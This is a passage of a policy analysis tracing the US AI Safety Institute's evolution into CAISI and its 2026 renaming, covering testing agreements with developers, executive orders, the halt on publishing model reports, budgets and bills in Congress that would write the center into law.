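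The institute remained small, with about 30 staff in Washington and San Francisco in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025). It extended its reach through the consortium, for which NIST began seeking members on November 2, 2023. Members signed a cooperative research agreement, an ordinary contract that federal laboratories use to work with outsiders, and helped develop guidelines and measurement methods. By the order's first anniversary, the Department of Commerce counted about 280 members. Meyer (2025) reported in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that they included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta, but not Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla.

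The institute released its first draft guidance on July 26, 2024, which was 270 days after Biden signed the order. The guidance was meant to help developers evaluate and reduce the risks of their own models. Joining the consortium did not oblige anyone to follow such guidance or to show the government an unreleased model.

### What the 2024 agreements gave the government

On August 29, 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the institute's separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each agreement would give the institute access to the company's major new models before and after public release. The institute and each company would also do joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work closely with the British institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

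The institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were memorandums of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described as not legally binding. If a company had withheld a model, or delivered it the night before release, the institute could have complained but not gone to court. The announcement included no minimum testing period and no way to delay a release. NIST also did not specify what kind of access it would get, which could range from ordinary use of a finished product to use of a version without safeguards.

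The institute had a third agreement, with xAI, which the Biden administration had negotiated and signed without announcing it. The public learned of it in March 2025, when Ben Buchanan, a former adviser to Biden on AI, mentioned it on a podcast. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* reported his remark and said it was unclear whether xAI had ever offered a model for testing. Anthropic, by contrast, said when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 that both the American and British institutes had tested the model before its release.

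In October 2024, Biden issued a national security memorandum, reproduced in the online archive The American Presidency Project, that named the institute and assigned it duties. The institute would be the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing, and would assess risks from cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems acting autonomously. Nuclear risks stayed with the Department of Energy, and other agencies would handle tests that required classified information. Any agency that tested a model was to send the institute its results within 30 days, and the institute was to report to the president at least once a year.

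The memorandum gave the institute a more secure place among federal agencies but no more power over companies. Biden told it to seek preliminary tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days, but this was "subject to private sector cooperation", so companies could refuse.

### Why the institute outlived the order

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This removed the presidential instruction behind the compulsory reports, for which the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule but not completed one. The revocation did not close the institute, because the department had created it, Congress had given NIST its powers and budget, and none of these depended on the order. Nor could it take away NIST's authority to test models, since that authority came from law. Biden's order had included the usual clause stating that it did not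 affect any authority the law gave to a department.

Trump could still have closed the institute by other means. On January 23 he signed Executive Order 14179, directing his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). Agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind, as the law allowed, anything that conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI. The institute was an obvious candidate for this review because the Commerce Department had publicly tied it to Biden's order from the start. The new commerce secretary could also have reassigned the staff and dropped the name without any law or presidential order. Brookings, a Washington think tank, published a proposal for Congress to remove this weakness by authorizing the institute permanently.

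The institute's legal form explains why it did not disappear automatically on January 20, but not why nobody abolished it afterward. It survived partly because Republicans had supported NIST's work on AI before the institute existed. The 2020 act wrote into law an AI initiative from Trump's first term. In December 2024, Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* quoted Republican senator Mike Rounds praising NIST as a potentially efficient source of technical help for the whole government. Howard Lutnick, Trump's choice for Commerce Secretary, said at his confirmation hearing that NIST had some of the world's greatest scientists and that he wanted a "light-touch," standards-based approach to AI. A body inside NIST was easier for him to keep than a separate safety agency would have been.

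### The threat to the staff

The institute came closer to closing in February 2025, because of its employees' contracts. Its leader, Kelly, had announced her departure early that month, and NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year. At the AI summit in Paris, to which the institute's staff were not invited, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

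On February 19, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts were part of a government-wide campaign by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting operation that Musk led. DOGE targeted employees in their probationary period, usually the first year of a federal job, when they are easiest to dismiss. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was only about a year old. Meyer wrote that the cuts might end the institute.

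Axios could not establish whether officials were targeting the institute for its work or going after the people who were easiest to fire. The second explanation is plausible, because the same cuts threatened more than half the staff of CHIPS for America, a program Congress had created and funded by law to bring semiconductor manufacturing back to the country. A statute would therefore have given the AI institute's staff little protection in February 2025, because they were vulnerable as new hires.

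Lawmakers, companies and campaigners objected quickly. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology policy lobbying group, called cuts at NIST "a gift to China". By early March the office had avoided the cuts for the time being. Axios attributed this to objections in Congress, general support from the technology industry, and the staff's technical expertise.

These reasons fit Carpenter's theory of autonomy fairly well. The institute had supporters who otherwise had little in common, and skills that the government could not easily replace. But Axios listed the reasons in a single sentence and did not show which had changed anyone's mind. Industry's support may also have depended on the institute's weakness, since AI companies might have been slower to defend an office that could delay their products. Some observers saw xAI's agreement as a good sign for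 the institute because Musk owned the company and was directing the cuts.

### From safety to standards and innovation

Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on June 3, 2025. He explained the change in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He said innovators would no longer be limited by "these standards". The complaint is hard to apply to the institute, which had no power to regulate and issued only voluntary guidance. Lutnick also promised in the statement that AI systems would remain secure to the government's own national security standards. Paulo Carvao, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory" the next day (Carvao, 2025).

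Before Lutnick removed "safety" from the name, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who supported the institute, had proposed a bill that would have called it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

The stated tasks changed less than Lutnick's language might suggest, particularly if the comparison includes Biden's memorandum of October 2024.

| Subject | Announcement, November 2023 | Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 |
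|---|---|---|---|
| Dealings with developers | Work with industry, universities and civil society | Government's main contact for voluntary testing | Industry's main contact for testing and joint research; voluntary agreements |
| Risks to evaluate | Emerging risks and known effects | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, autonomous systems; where appropriate, bias, privacy and free expression | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
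| Standards and guidance | Safety, security, testing, and authenticating AI-generated content | Measuring and managing risks, including harassment and impersonation | Measuring and improving security; helping industry to develop voluntary standards |
| Foreign AI systems | No specific task | No specific task in the section on testing | Look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems; assess international competition |
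| Other governments | Align work with allied institutes | No specific task in the section on testing | Oppose burdensome foreign rules; secure American dominance of standards |

Lutnick kept almost all of the core of the 2024 mandate, including the role of main contact, the unclassified testing and the three named threats. He dropped autonomous systems from the list of examples, along with bias and civil rights. He added work on foreign AI systems and asked the center to look for covert malicious behavior in AI systems, but he listed that task under systems made by America's adversaries.

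Removing bias from the center's work affected the center more than NIST, because the 2020 act still directs NIST to support guidelines for testing AI for bias. The secretary cannot repeal the act, but he could decide that the center would not do this work.

In MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from Carson's organization, Carson described the renaming as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission" and attributed this continuity to support from both parties, industry and the public. He wanted Congress to give the center enough money and authority. Carson had sharply criticized the administration in February, so he was not simply flattering it, though a lobbyist who wants to preserve an office has good reason to emphasize what the administration has kept.

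Carvao came to the opposite view. In June he saw a shift of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". A month later, in an article on the new name, he described a pivot in AI governance from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. Nextgov took a position between the two, reporting that the center would pay more attention to AI's commercial potential while still evaluating its safety and vulnerabilities.

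The task list supports Carson's view of the tests themselves and Carvao's view of their purpose. An engineer checking whether a model can help to design a pathogen could have done much the same work in May and in July. But the reasons for choosing that test had narrowed, and the institute's public mandate no longer included some questions it could have asked in 2024, such as whether a model treats people unfairly. The new government mostly kept what it wanted and removed the rest, as the theory of present political control would predict.

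### The Action Plan of July 2025

On July 23, 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had requested in Order 14179. It gave the center a larger role than one would have expected after the February cuts. The center would lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, working with the models' developers and with agencies that had expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. The White House also wanted federal agencies, including the center, to recruit leading AI researchers.

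Several of the center's duties went beyond Lutnick's list. It was to help other agencies evaluate the AI systems they used, and to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. It would also work with DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, on a program to understand how AI systems work internally and keep them under control. Lutnick had left concerns about control off his list of examples less than two months earlier.

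The White House also asked the center to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and to publish evaluations where appropriate. At the same time, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. The center would again examine the political content of AI output, but only in foreign models. On September 30, 2025, the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found them weaker than leading American models in performance and security.

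The plan was a statement of policy, so it could set the center's priorities but could not require companies to cooperate. Access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still depended on the 2024 agreements. The Commerce Department later renegotiated those agreements to reflect the plan and Lutnick's instructions, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

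## The United States in 2026: testing, secrecy and a third name

The center began 2026 with many tasks from the Action Plan but no statute of its own. Its leaders, publications and role in testing new models therefore depended on decisions by the Commerce Department and the White House. Officials there changed all three during the year without needing a vote in Congress.

### A director for four days

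In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead the center, but he held the post for only four days. Burns had worked at OpenAI and, most recently, at Anthropic, which was then in a public dispute with the administration. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security".

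Accounts differ on who removed Burns. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the department's account that it changed its mind while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the White House stepped in, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic. Both could be true, since the White House could have told the department to make the change. The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

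A statute would not necessarily have kept Burns in the job, because the president can normally dismiss the head of an executive agency even if Congress created the post. But Congress could have set qualifications for the job or required the Senate's consent, and the administration would then have had to defend its choice in public. The episode probably also made recruitment harder, because a handful of companies employ many of the people who know frontier models best, and having worked at one of those companies had apparently become a disqualification.

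The White House was gaining influence over the center at about the same time. Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help him manage the center, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information. The officials were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick could offer to share control because no law specified who should run the center.

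### The May agreements

In early May, the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the center test their models. xAI already had an unannounced agreement from the Biden years. Axios reported that the new agreements covered evaluations before and after release, as well as joint research. Including the renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the center now had agreements with five of the leading American developers. The announcement came a day after reports that the administration might require some form of clearance for new models, so companies had a reason to cooperate.

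Later that month, the department deleted the web page describing the three new agreements. The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* noted that the department never explained why. The deletion did not cancel the agreements, and Transformer's sources said in July that the center was still testing frontier models. But the public lost the official account of what the companies had promised, so nobody outside the government could easily tell whether the terms had changed.

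NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of the consortium it set up alongside the institute in 2023. The National (2026) reported that the renamed Artificial Intelligence Consortium would focus on innovation and adoption, with six groups working on different aspects of measurement and evaluation.

### Order 14409

Trump had planned to sign an executive order on frontier models on May 21, with the leaders of the main AI companies beside him. He called off the ceremony after a few last-minute calls, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. They found the cancellation striking because the order already disclaimed any mandatory authority over the industry. Trump signed a version of it on June 2.

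In his order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump gave the main work on frontier models to the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks. They had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could show the government a powerful model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. Trump ruled out any licensing requirement.

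Trump did not mention the center, just as Biden had not mentioned the institute in Order 14110. The three lead agencies had to consult the Secretary of Commerce, through NIST's director, on the work as a whole. But the NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and Trump did not include Commerce or NIST among those the director had to consult on that decision.

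Some of this followed earlier practice. Biden's 2024 memorandum had also left classified tests to other agencies, and NIST still describes the center's evaluations as unclassified. The order's testing process covered only cyber capabilities, so it did not directly affect the center's work on biological and chemical weapons. However, less than a year earlier, the Action Plan had given the center the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks. Trump left that assignment in place but set up a second arrangement that overlapped with it and gave the center's host only an advisory role.

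The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order did not define a covered frontier model, provided no new money and left it unclear which organizations should do technical work such as building the benchmarks. Developers could also decline to take part. The order therefore moved responsibility away from the center without giving the new group any more power over companies than the center had.

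### The halt on model reports

A week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies implemented it. The *Journal* report, relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, named Cairncross as one of the officials responsible. It linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center was still expected to test models and share its results inside the government.

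Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed account of how a model can break into computer systems could help an attacker, and companies may be more willing to hand over unreleased models if the results stay private. But the officials reportedly stopped all the reports, when they could have removed only the dangerous details. Some people in the administration also thought the order had given a new group the work the center was already doing, so rivalry between offices may have contributed.

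Members of both parties pressed for an end to the halt. On June 30, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the center resume publishing, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, although the center formally belonged to Lutnick's department. He cited an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro that the center had published on May 1.

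The halt had at least one exception. On July 17, NIST published the center's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which evaluates a Chinese company's model that anyone can download. The center judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of an OpenAI model about six months older. It also found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the halt or approved this report individually.

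Even the reports on Chinese models had become narrower. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained to Lutnick that the center no longer published results on how Chinese models manipulate content. The White House had asked for this kind of study in its Action Plan. Some of the center's findings were still available, since Khanna quoted one from a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. But in November the Associated Press (AP) described the center as having stopped publishing its research.

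In Carpenter's theory, an agency wins freedom from politicians by showing outsiders what it can do, and the halt made this much harder for the center. The center's existing supporters could do little to reverse the halt, although objections from Congress and general support from industry had apparently helped to save the staff's jobs in early 2025. In 2026, OpenAI asked for a stronger center and members of both parties asked for its reports, but the administration did not restore regular publication. The government would have lost the staff's skills by firing them, but officials could keep using the center's findings without publishing them.

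### Who decided on Anthropic's models

On June 12, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The controls kept foreign nationals from using them, Semafor reported, and Anthropic took both offline. The action was a good test of the center's influence because it was the government's strongest against an AI model that year and depended on a judgment about what the models could do.

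Lutnick signed the letter, but several more senior or better-connected people took part in the decision. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who had no direct responsibility for testing AI. Transformer attributed the outcome to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. It described Lutnick as having had less influence. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

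The center played a small part. Its staff seem to have tested the model days before Anthropic withdrew it, and someone reportedly briefed Fall on its capabilities, but Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little effect on the decision. Transformer's list of officials involved in the early discussions, taken from Politico, included people from the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control office, but nobody from the center or NIST. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, after others had made the main decision.

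These accounts rely heavily on unnamed officials, who had reasons to exaggerate their own side's importance. The accounts differ on Lutnick, whom one senior official praised to Axios for "fixing a problem", but neither describes the center as having significant influence.

The department's power in this episode came from a 2018 export control law, which lets it require a license before a company shares certain technology with foreigners. Lutnick could therefore force Anthropic to act. The center is in the same department, but another part administers the law, so the center could only ask to see a model. Writing the center into law would not have changed this unless Congress also required officials to obtain or consider the center's findings before acting.

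Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to users whom the government had approved. Transformer reported that the center again had only a peripheral role in the decision. It also pointed out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published about their new models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American center. This comparison may be a little unfair, because companies choose what to include and the center could have reported problems to them privately. Still, readers of those documents would have learned much more about British testing than American testing.

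### An unpublished framework and a vacant post

A White House official told Semafor that the agencies had finished the voluntary testing framework by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details on August 4, when the White House was due to brief them. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way, and noted that a company left out of the briefing would have to decide whether to join a program it could not read about. The same day, Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained about the administration's "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

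The White House had not released the framework by September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. Around the start of November, Cairncross's office declined to hand over key documents despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore still could not check what tests the government ran under the framework or how much of the work went to the center.

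Fall resigned in August, after about three months. A Commerce official told reporters that his appointment was "always intended to be temporary", though the department had not described it that way in April. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director only at the end of June, took over as the center's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks, but Raman was still acting director three months later.

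This arrangement kept the center under a scientist and tied it more closely to its host, but it also gave a second demanding job to a man who already ran a national laboratory. From August the center had nobody whose main job was to argue for publishing the reports or for a larger part in the framework, as a permanent director with close ties to Lutnick or the president might have done.

### The third name

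On September 29, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. Under the order, the new term covers everything in Congress's definition of AI in the 2020 act, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the Washington law firm Wiley. Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reported that Trump also gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

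The Center for AI Standards and Innovation then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The 2025 renaming had begun with a judgment about the center's work, but this one followed an instruction from Trump that applied across the executive branch. NASA, for instance, changed the title of Friesen's 2024 explainer to *What is Super Intelligence?* Replacing only the old term would have produced a "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", but whoever chose the new name also moved innovation ahead of standards.

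The tasks on NIST's website closely follow those that Lutnick set in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The third name is therefore poor evidence that the body's work has changed. The halt on reports is better evidence, although it did not change the official list of tasks.

### Closer to the White House

On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. That month he also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, responsible for coordinating the government's work on AI.

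On October 12, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the government made decisions on AI. The events of June strongly supported the second point.

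An AP story of November 8, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), described a looser arrangement. Two former government officials said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. The two reports may describe the same change at different stages, or the administration may have chosen an informal arrangement over formal transfers.

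Some critics fear that the White House will politicize decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials could alter or suppress the center's findings to please the technology industry. No source has documented officials changing a finding. But Cairncross reportedly helped to order the halt on publication, and under the October plan the center's senior officials would have reported to him, among others. He would have been in a good position to influence both what they wrote and what the public saw.

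Others told the AP that the new arrangement could give the center more prominence, and perhaps more money. This is plausible too, because the center's tests had little effect on the decision about Anthropic, and staff with regular access to Kratsios and Cairncross might have had more influence. Britain's experience gives this view some support, since people from its institute have advised prime ministers while the institute has kept publishing. The American staff, however, gained access to the White House while the halt was still in place, so officials could use findings that outsiders could not judge.

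The center never had legal independence, although the AP called it "an independent division" of the Commerce Department. Its staff relied mostly on custom for protection, since politicians had usually left NIST's scientists to make their own measurements. An informal reporting line can weaken that custom without any formal decision that Congress or a court could review.

### Comparing the budgets

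The AP put the center's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer had reported in July that Britain spent almost six times as much. The two ratios differ mainly because the outlets counted different things as the American budget.

Congress appropriated $10 million to the center for the year, and the federal Technology Modernization Fund lent it another $10 million, spread over two years. Transformer added half of the loan to the appropriation, for a total of $15 million. The British institute's £66 million, about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound, is 8.6 times the appropriation and 5.7 times that total.

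The lower ratio better reflects what the center could spend in 2026, while the higher one better reflects the funding it can expect to continue. Neither includes the additional £120 million that Britain pledged in October. Transformer also reported that the British institute had more than three times as many staff as the center. White House support could help the center ask for more money, but only Congress can appropriate it, and Congress was still considering proposals for a larger budget.

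### Guidance without results

While the halt on model reports continued, NIST kept publishing guidance. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft guide to attacks on AI systems and defenses against them. On November 24, the center asked for public comments by February 22 on a draft of its own, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model. A tester might measure it by comparing how far novices get with a difficult laboratory task with a chatbot and with only a search engine.

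Guidance of this kind can help companies and outside laboratories run better tests, but it can't replace the halted reports, which were meant to show the public how particular models performed. Even if a company follows the center's advice closely, there may be no government result to check its claims against.

The 2020 act covers guidelines and testing methods, but no law requires the center to publish what it finds about a particular model. The center continued to publish guidelines and methods but stopped publishing most of its findings about particular models. This is weak evidence that the statute made the difference, because officials who wanted to keep models' dangerous abilities secret had little reason to object to a general guide on measuring them.

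## The bills that would write the American center into law

Members of Congress began trying to write the American institute into law within six months of its announcement. In April 2024, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have authorized the AI Safety Institute inside NIST. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill that July, but the full Senate never voted on it.

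The two senators introduced a new version on February 26, 2026. Young's office said in *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026) that it reflected Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the center. Lutnick had changed the center without Congress, and the senators then revised their bill to match. If passed, the bill would protect something closer to Lutnick's 2025 center than to Raimondo's 2023 institute.

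Two House proposals followed in June. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had wanted a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, sponsored the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee approved late that month. He and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, also released a discussion draft of a much larger Great American AI Act, to gather comments before introducing a bill. The table compares the center proposed in the Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), the June 16 text of the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), and the June 2 draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

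| | Future of AI Innovation Act | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | NIST | NIST | Commerce Department, with no mention of NIST as host |
| Head | No separate post; NIST's director sets up the center | Commerce Secretary appoints a director | Commerce Secretary appoints a director |
| Testing by the center | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary, alongside compulsory private audits |
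| Authorized money | No sum for the center | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees |
| Experts hired outside normal pay rules | Raises NIST's limit from 15 to 30 | Up to 15 | No limit |
| Publication | May publish combined, anonymous data | Must publish guidance; may publish test results | Must publish summaries of audit findings |
| Yearly report to Congress | On the work of a consortium | On budget, goals and AI capabilities | On budget, goals and AI capabilities |
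| Expiry | None | After 5 years | After 3 years |

### What the center would do

The Young-Cantwell bill would create a center much like an ordinary standards office. Its mission would be to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. Its 17 functions would include supporting red-teaming and cataloging existing tests, but also listing occupations that need AI training and finding ways for the government to use AI against fraud. The center could assess AI systems itself, using public information or information that companies volunteered. NIST and the Department of Energy would run a separate testing program for dangerous capabilities, using classified facilities at the national laboratories if necessary.

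The senators' list also includes guidelines for detecting and labeling content made by AI, a task from 2023 that Lutnick had left off his list. Obernolte and Trahan's draft includes that task and nearly everything else on the senators' list, often in the same words. It gives the center 27 duties in all.

Obernolte's committee bill is shorter and focuses more on national security. The center, which now does only unclassified evaluations, would run both classified and unclassified ones, testing American and foreign frontier models for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It would also decide which systems counted as "covered frontier systems". Trump's June order gave a very similar decision to the NSA's director, so the two agencies could end up using different definitions.

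Both of Obernolte's texts would give the center's director a place in any White House interagency process on AI policy and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This might have given the center more influence over the June decision on Anthropic's models, though still less than people close to the president would have had through their personal influence.

A fourth proposal, Democratic congressman Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), differs mainly in the center's leadership and safeguards. NIST's director or a designee would run the center, roughly as Raman has done since August. The bill authorizes $10 million for 2027 only, and its section on the center would expire after six years. Lieu kept "safety" among the center's purposes. The bill would also require the center to follow NIST's scientific-integrity rules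 and give staff and outsiders a confidential way to report violations. The other bills' sections on the center have no comparable protection against officials altering its findings.

### Twenty million dollars or a hundred

The $20 million in the committee bill came from a procedural limit rather than an estimate of what the center needed. Transformer reported that a House rule bars introduced bills from authorizing more for an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, and the center's ceiling was then $20 million. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" at the committee meeting and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. He withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that nobody yet knew how much the center would need. The chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher figure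 but did not want it to endanger the bill, and promised to work on the increase later.

With $20 million, the center would have twice its 2026 appropriation but only a third more than the $15 million it had to spend that year, and less than a quarter of the British institute's £66 million. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that this money would let the center do much the same work "a little bit better, and a little bit more". With $100 million, the center would have somewhat more than the British institute's regular budget.

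Either figure would only be an authorization, so Congress could appropriate less. The fees in the Great American AI Act might therefore matter more than its larger authorization. The center could charge auditors and large developers enough to recover its costs and spend the money without an appropriation, so it would have some income even in a year when Congress gave it nothing.

The limit on hiring could be almost as important. Obernolte's committee bill would let the Commerce Secretary appoint 15 experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. That would help the center compete with AI companies for only a few hires. Obernolte also proposed removing this limit, but withdrew the amendment for a similar reason.

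### Private auditors with a government license

The most ambitious part of the draft would have the center supervise private auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations. The center would license them, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and suspend or revoke the licenses of those that broke the rules. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year.

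Developers would first have to write and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks if they had more than $500 million in annual revenue and had trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations, the figure in Biden's 2023 order. A catastrophic risk would mean a foreseeable danger that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, by helping someone make a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Lutnick had dropped loss of control from the examples in his 2025 statement.

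An auditor would then check whether the company had followed the law and whether its plan was good enough. The draft's test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test could be very hard to apply, because the auditor would have to compare likely commercial and scientific benefits with a small and uncertain chance of many deaths. A lenient auditor could approve a dangerous model because it was very useful.

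The center would receive the results and could refer violations to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to order compliance. The Attorney General could also seek up to $1 million for each day a company violated the rules on plans and disclosure. But as Transformer noted, companies would not have to follow an auditor's recommendations, and the center would have no power to stop a release. A company could also cite the draft's confidentiality clause, which bars governments from using information given to the center to regulate the company that provided it. A court might have to decide how much of an audit the Attorney General could use.

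This arrangement would reduce, but not end, the center's dependence on whatever access developers chose to offer. A developer could still refuse to let the center's staff test a model, but it would have to accept an auditor, and the center would learn about the model from the auditor's report.

### Leaving NIST or the Commerce Department

Obernolte and Trahan would move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The committee bill would leave it in NIST, but under the bill the secretary "may" study moving it elsewhere in the department or making it a separate Commerce agency. The study would be optional, although Transformer wrote that the bill "calls for" it. If the secretary conducted the study, he would have to give it to Congress within 30 days of finishing it, with any recommendations on the center's funding and powers.

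Some lawmakers have considered going further and moving the center to the Department of Energy, War or State. According to Transformer, their main argument is that Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding faults in American products. The center's new name, which emphasizes innovation, gives this argument some support. Energy also has national security expertise, supercomputers and experience of testing for nuclear risks, while War has more expertise in military uses and State in diplomacy.

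However, Commerce has sometimes been harsh with AI companies, as when Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic. Moving the center would further separate its scientists from the office that administers those controls. A move to the War Department could also discourage companies from offering their models voluntarily, especially Anthropic after its dispute with Hegseth.

The arguments for keeping the center in NIST are NIST's reputation for careful measurement and the legal powers the center already uses there. Licensing auditors would be a different kind of work, and companies might become more guarded with NIST's scientists if the same agency could report them to the Attorney General. This is probably the best reason to move the center if Congress adopts the auditing plan. But NIST already runs a voluntary program that accredits private testing laboratories, so it would have some relevant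 experience. Without the auditing plan, a move would delay the center's work, might lead some staff to leave, and would give the center little more influence over the White House.

### What a statute could protect

A statute would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing or renaming the center without Congress. The AI Security and Innovation Act would name it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI from the name Lutnick chose in 2025. It would also give the center specific duties that a court or a congressional committee could hold the department to. Transformer suggested that this stability might attract more talented staff, which seems likely after the threatened dismissals of 2025.

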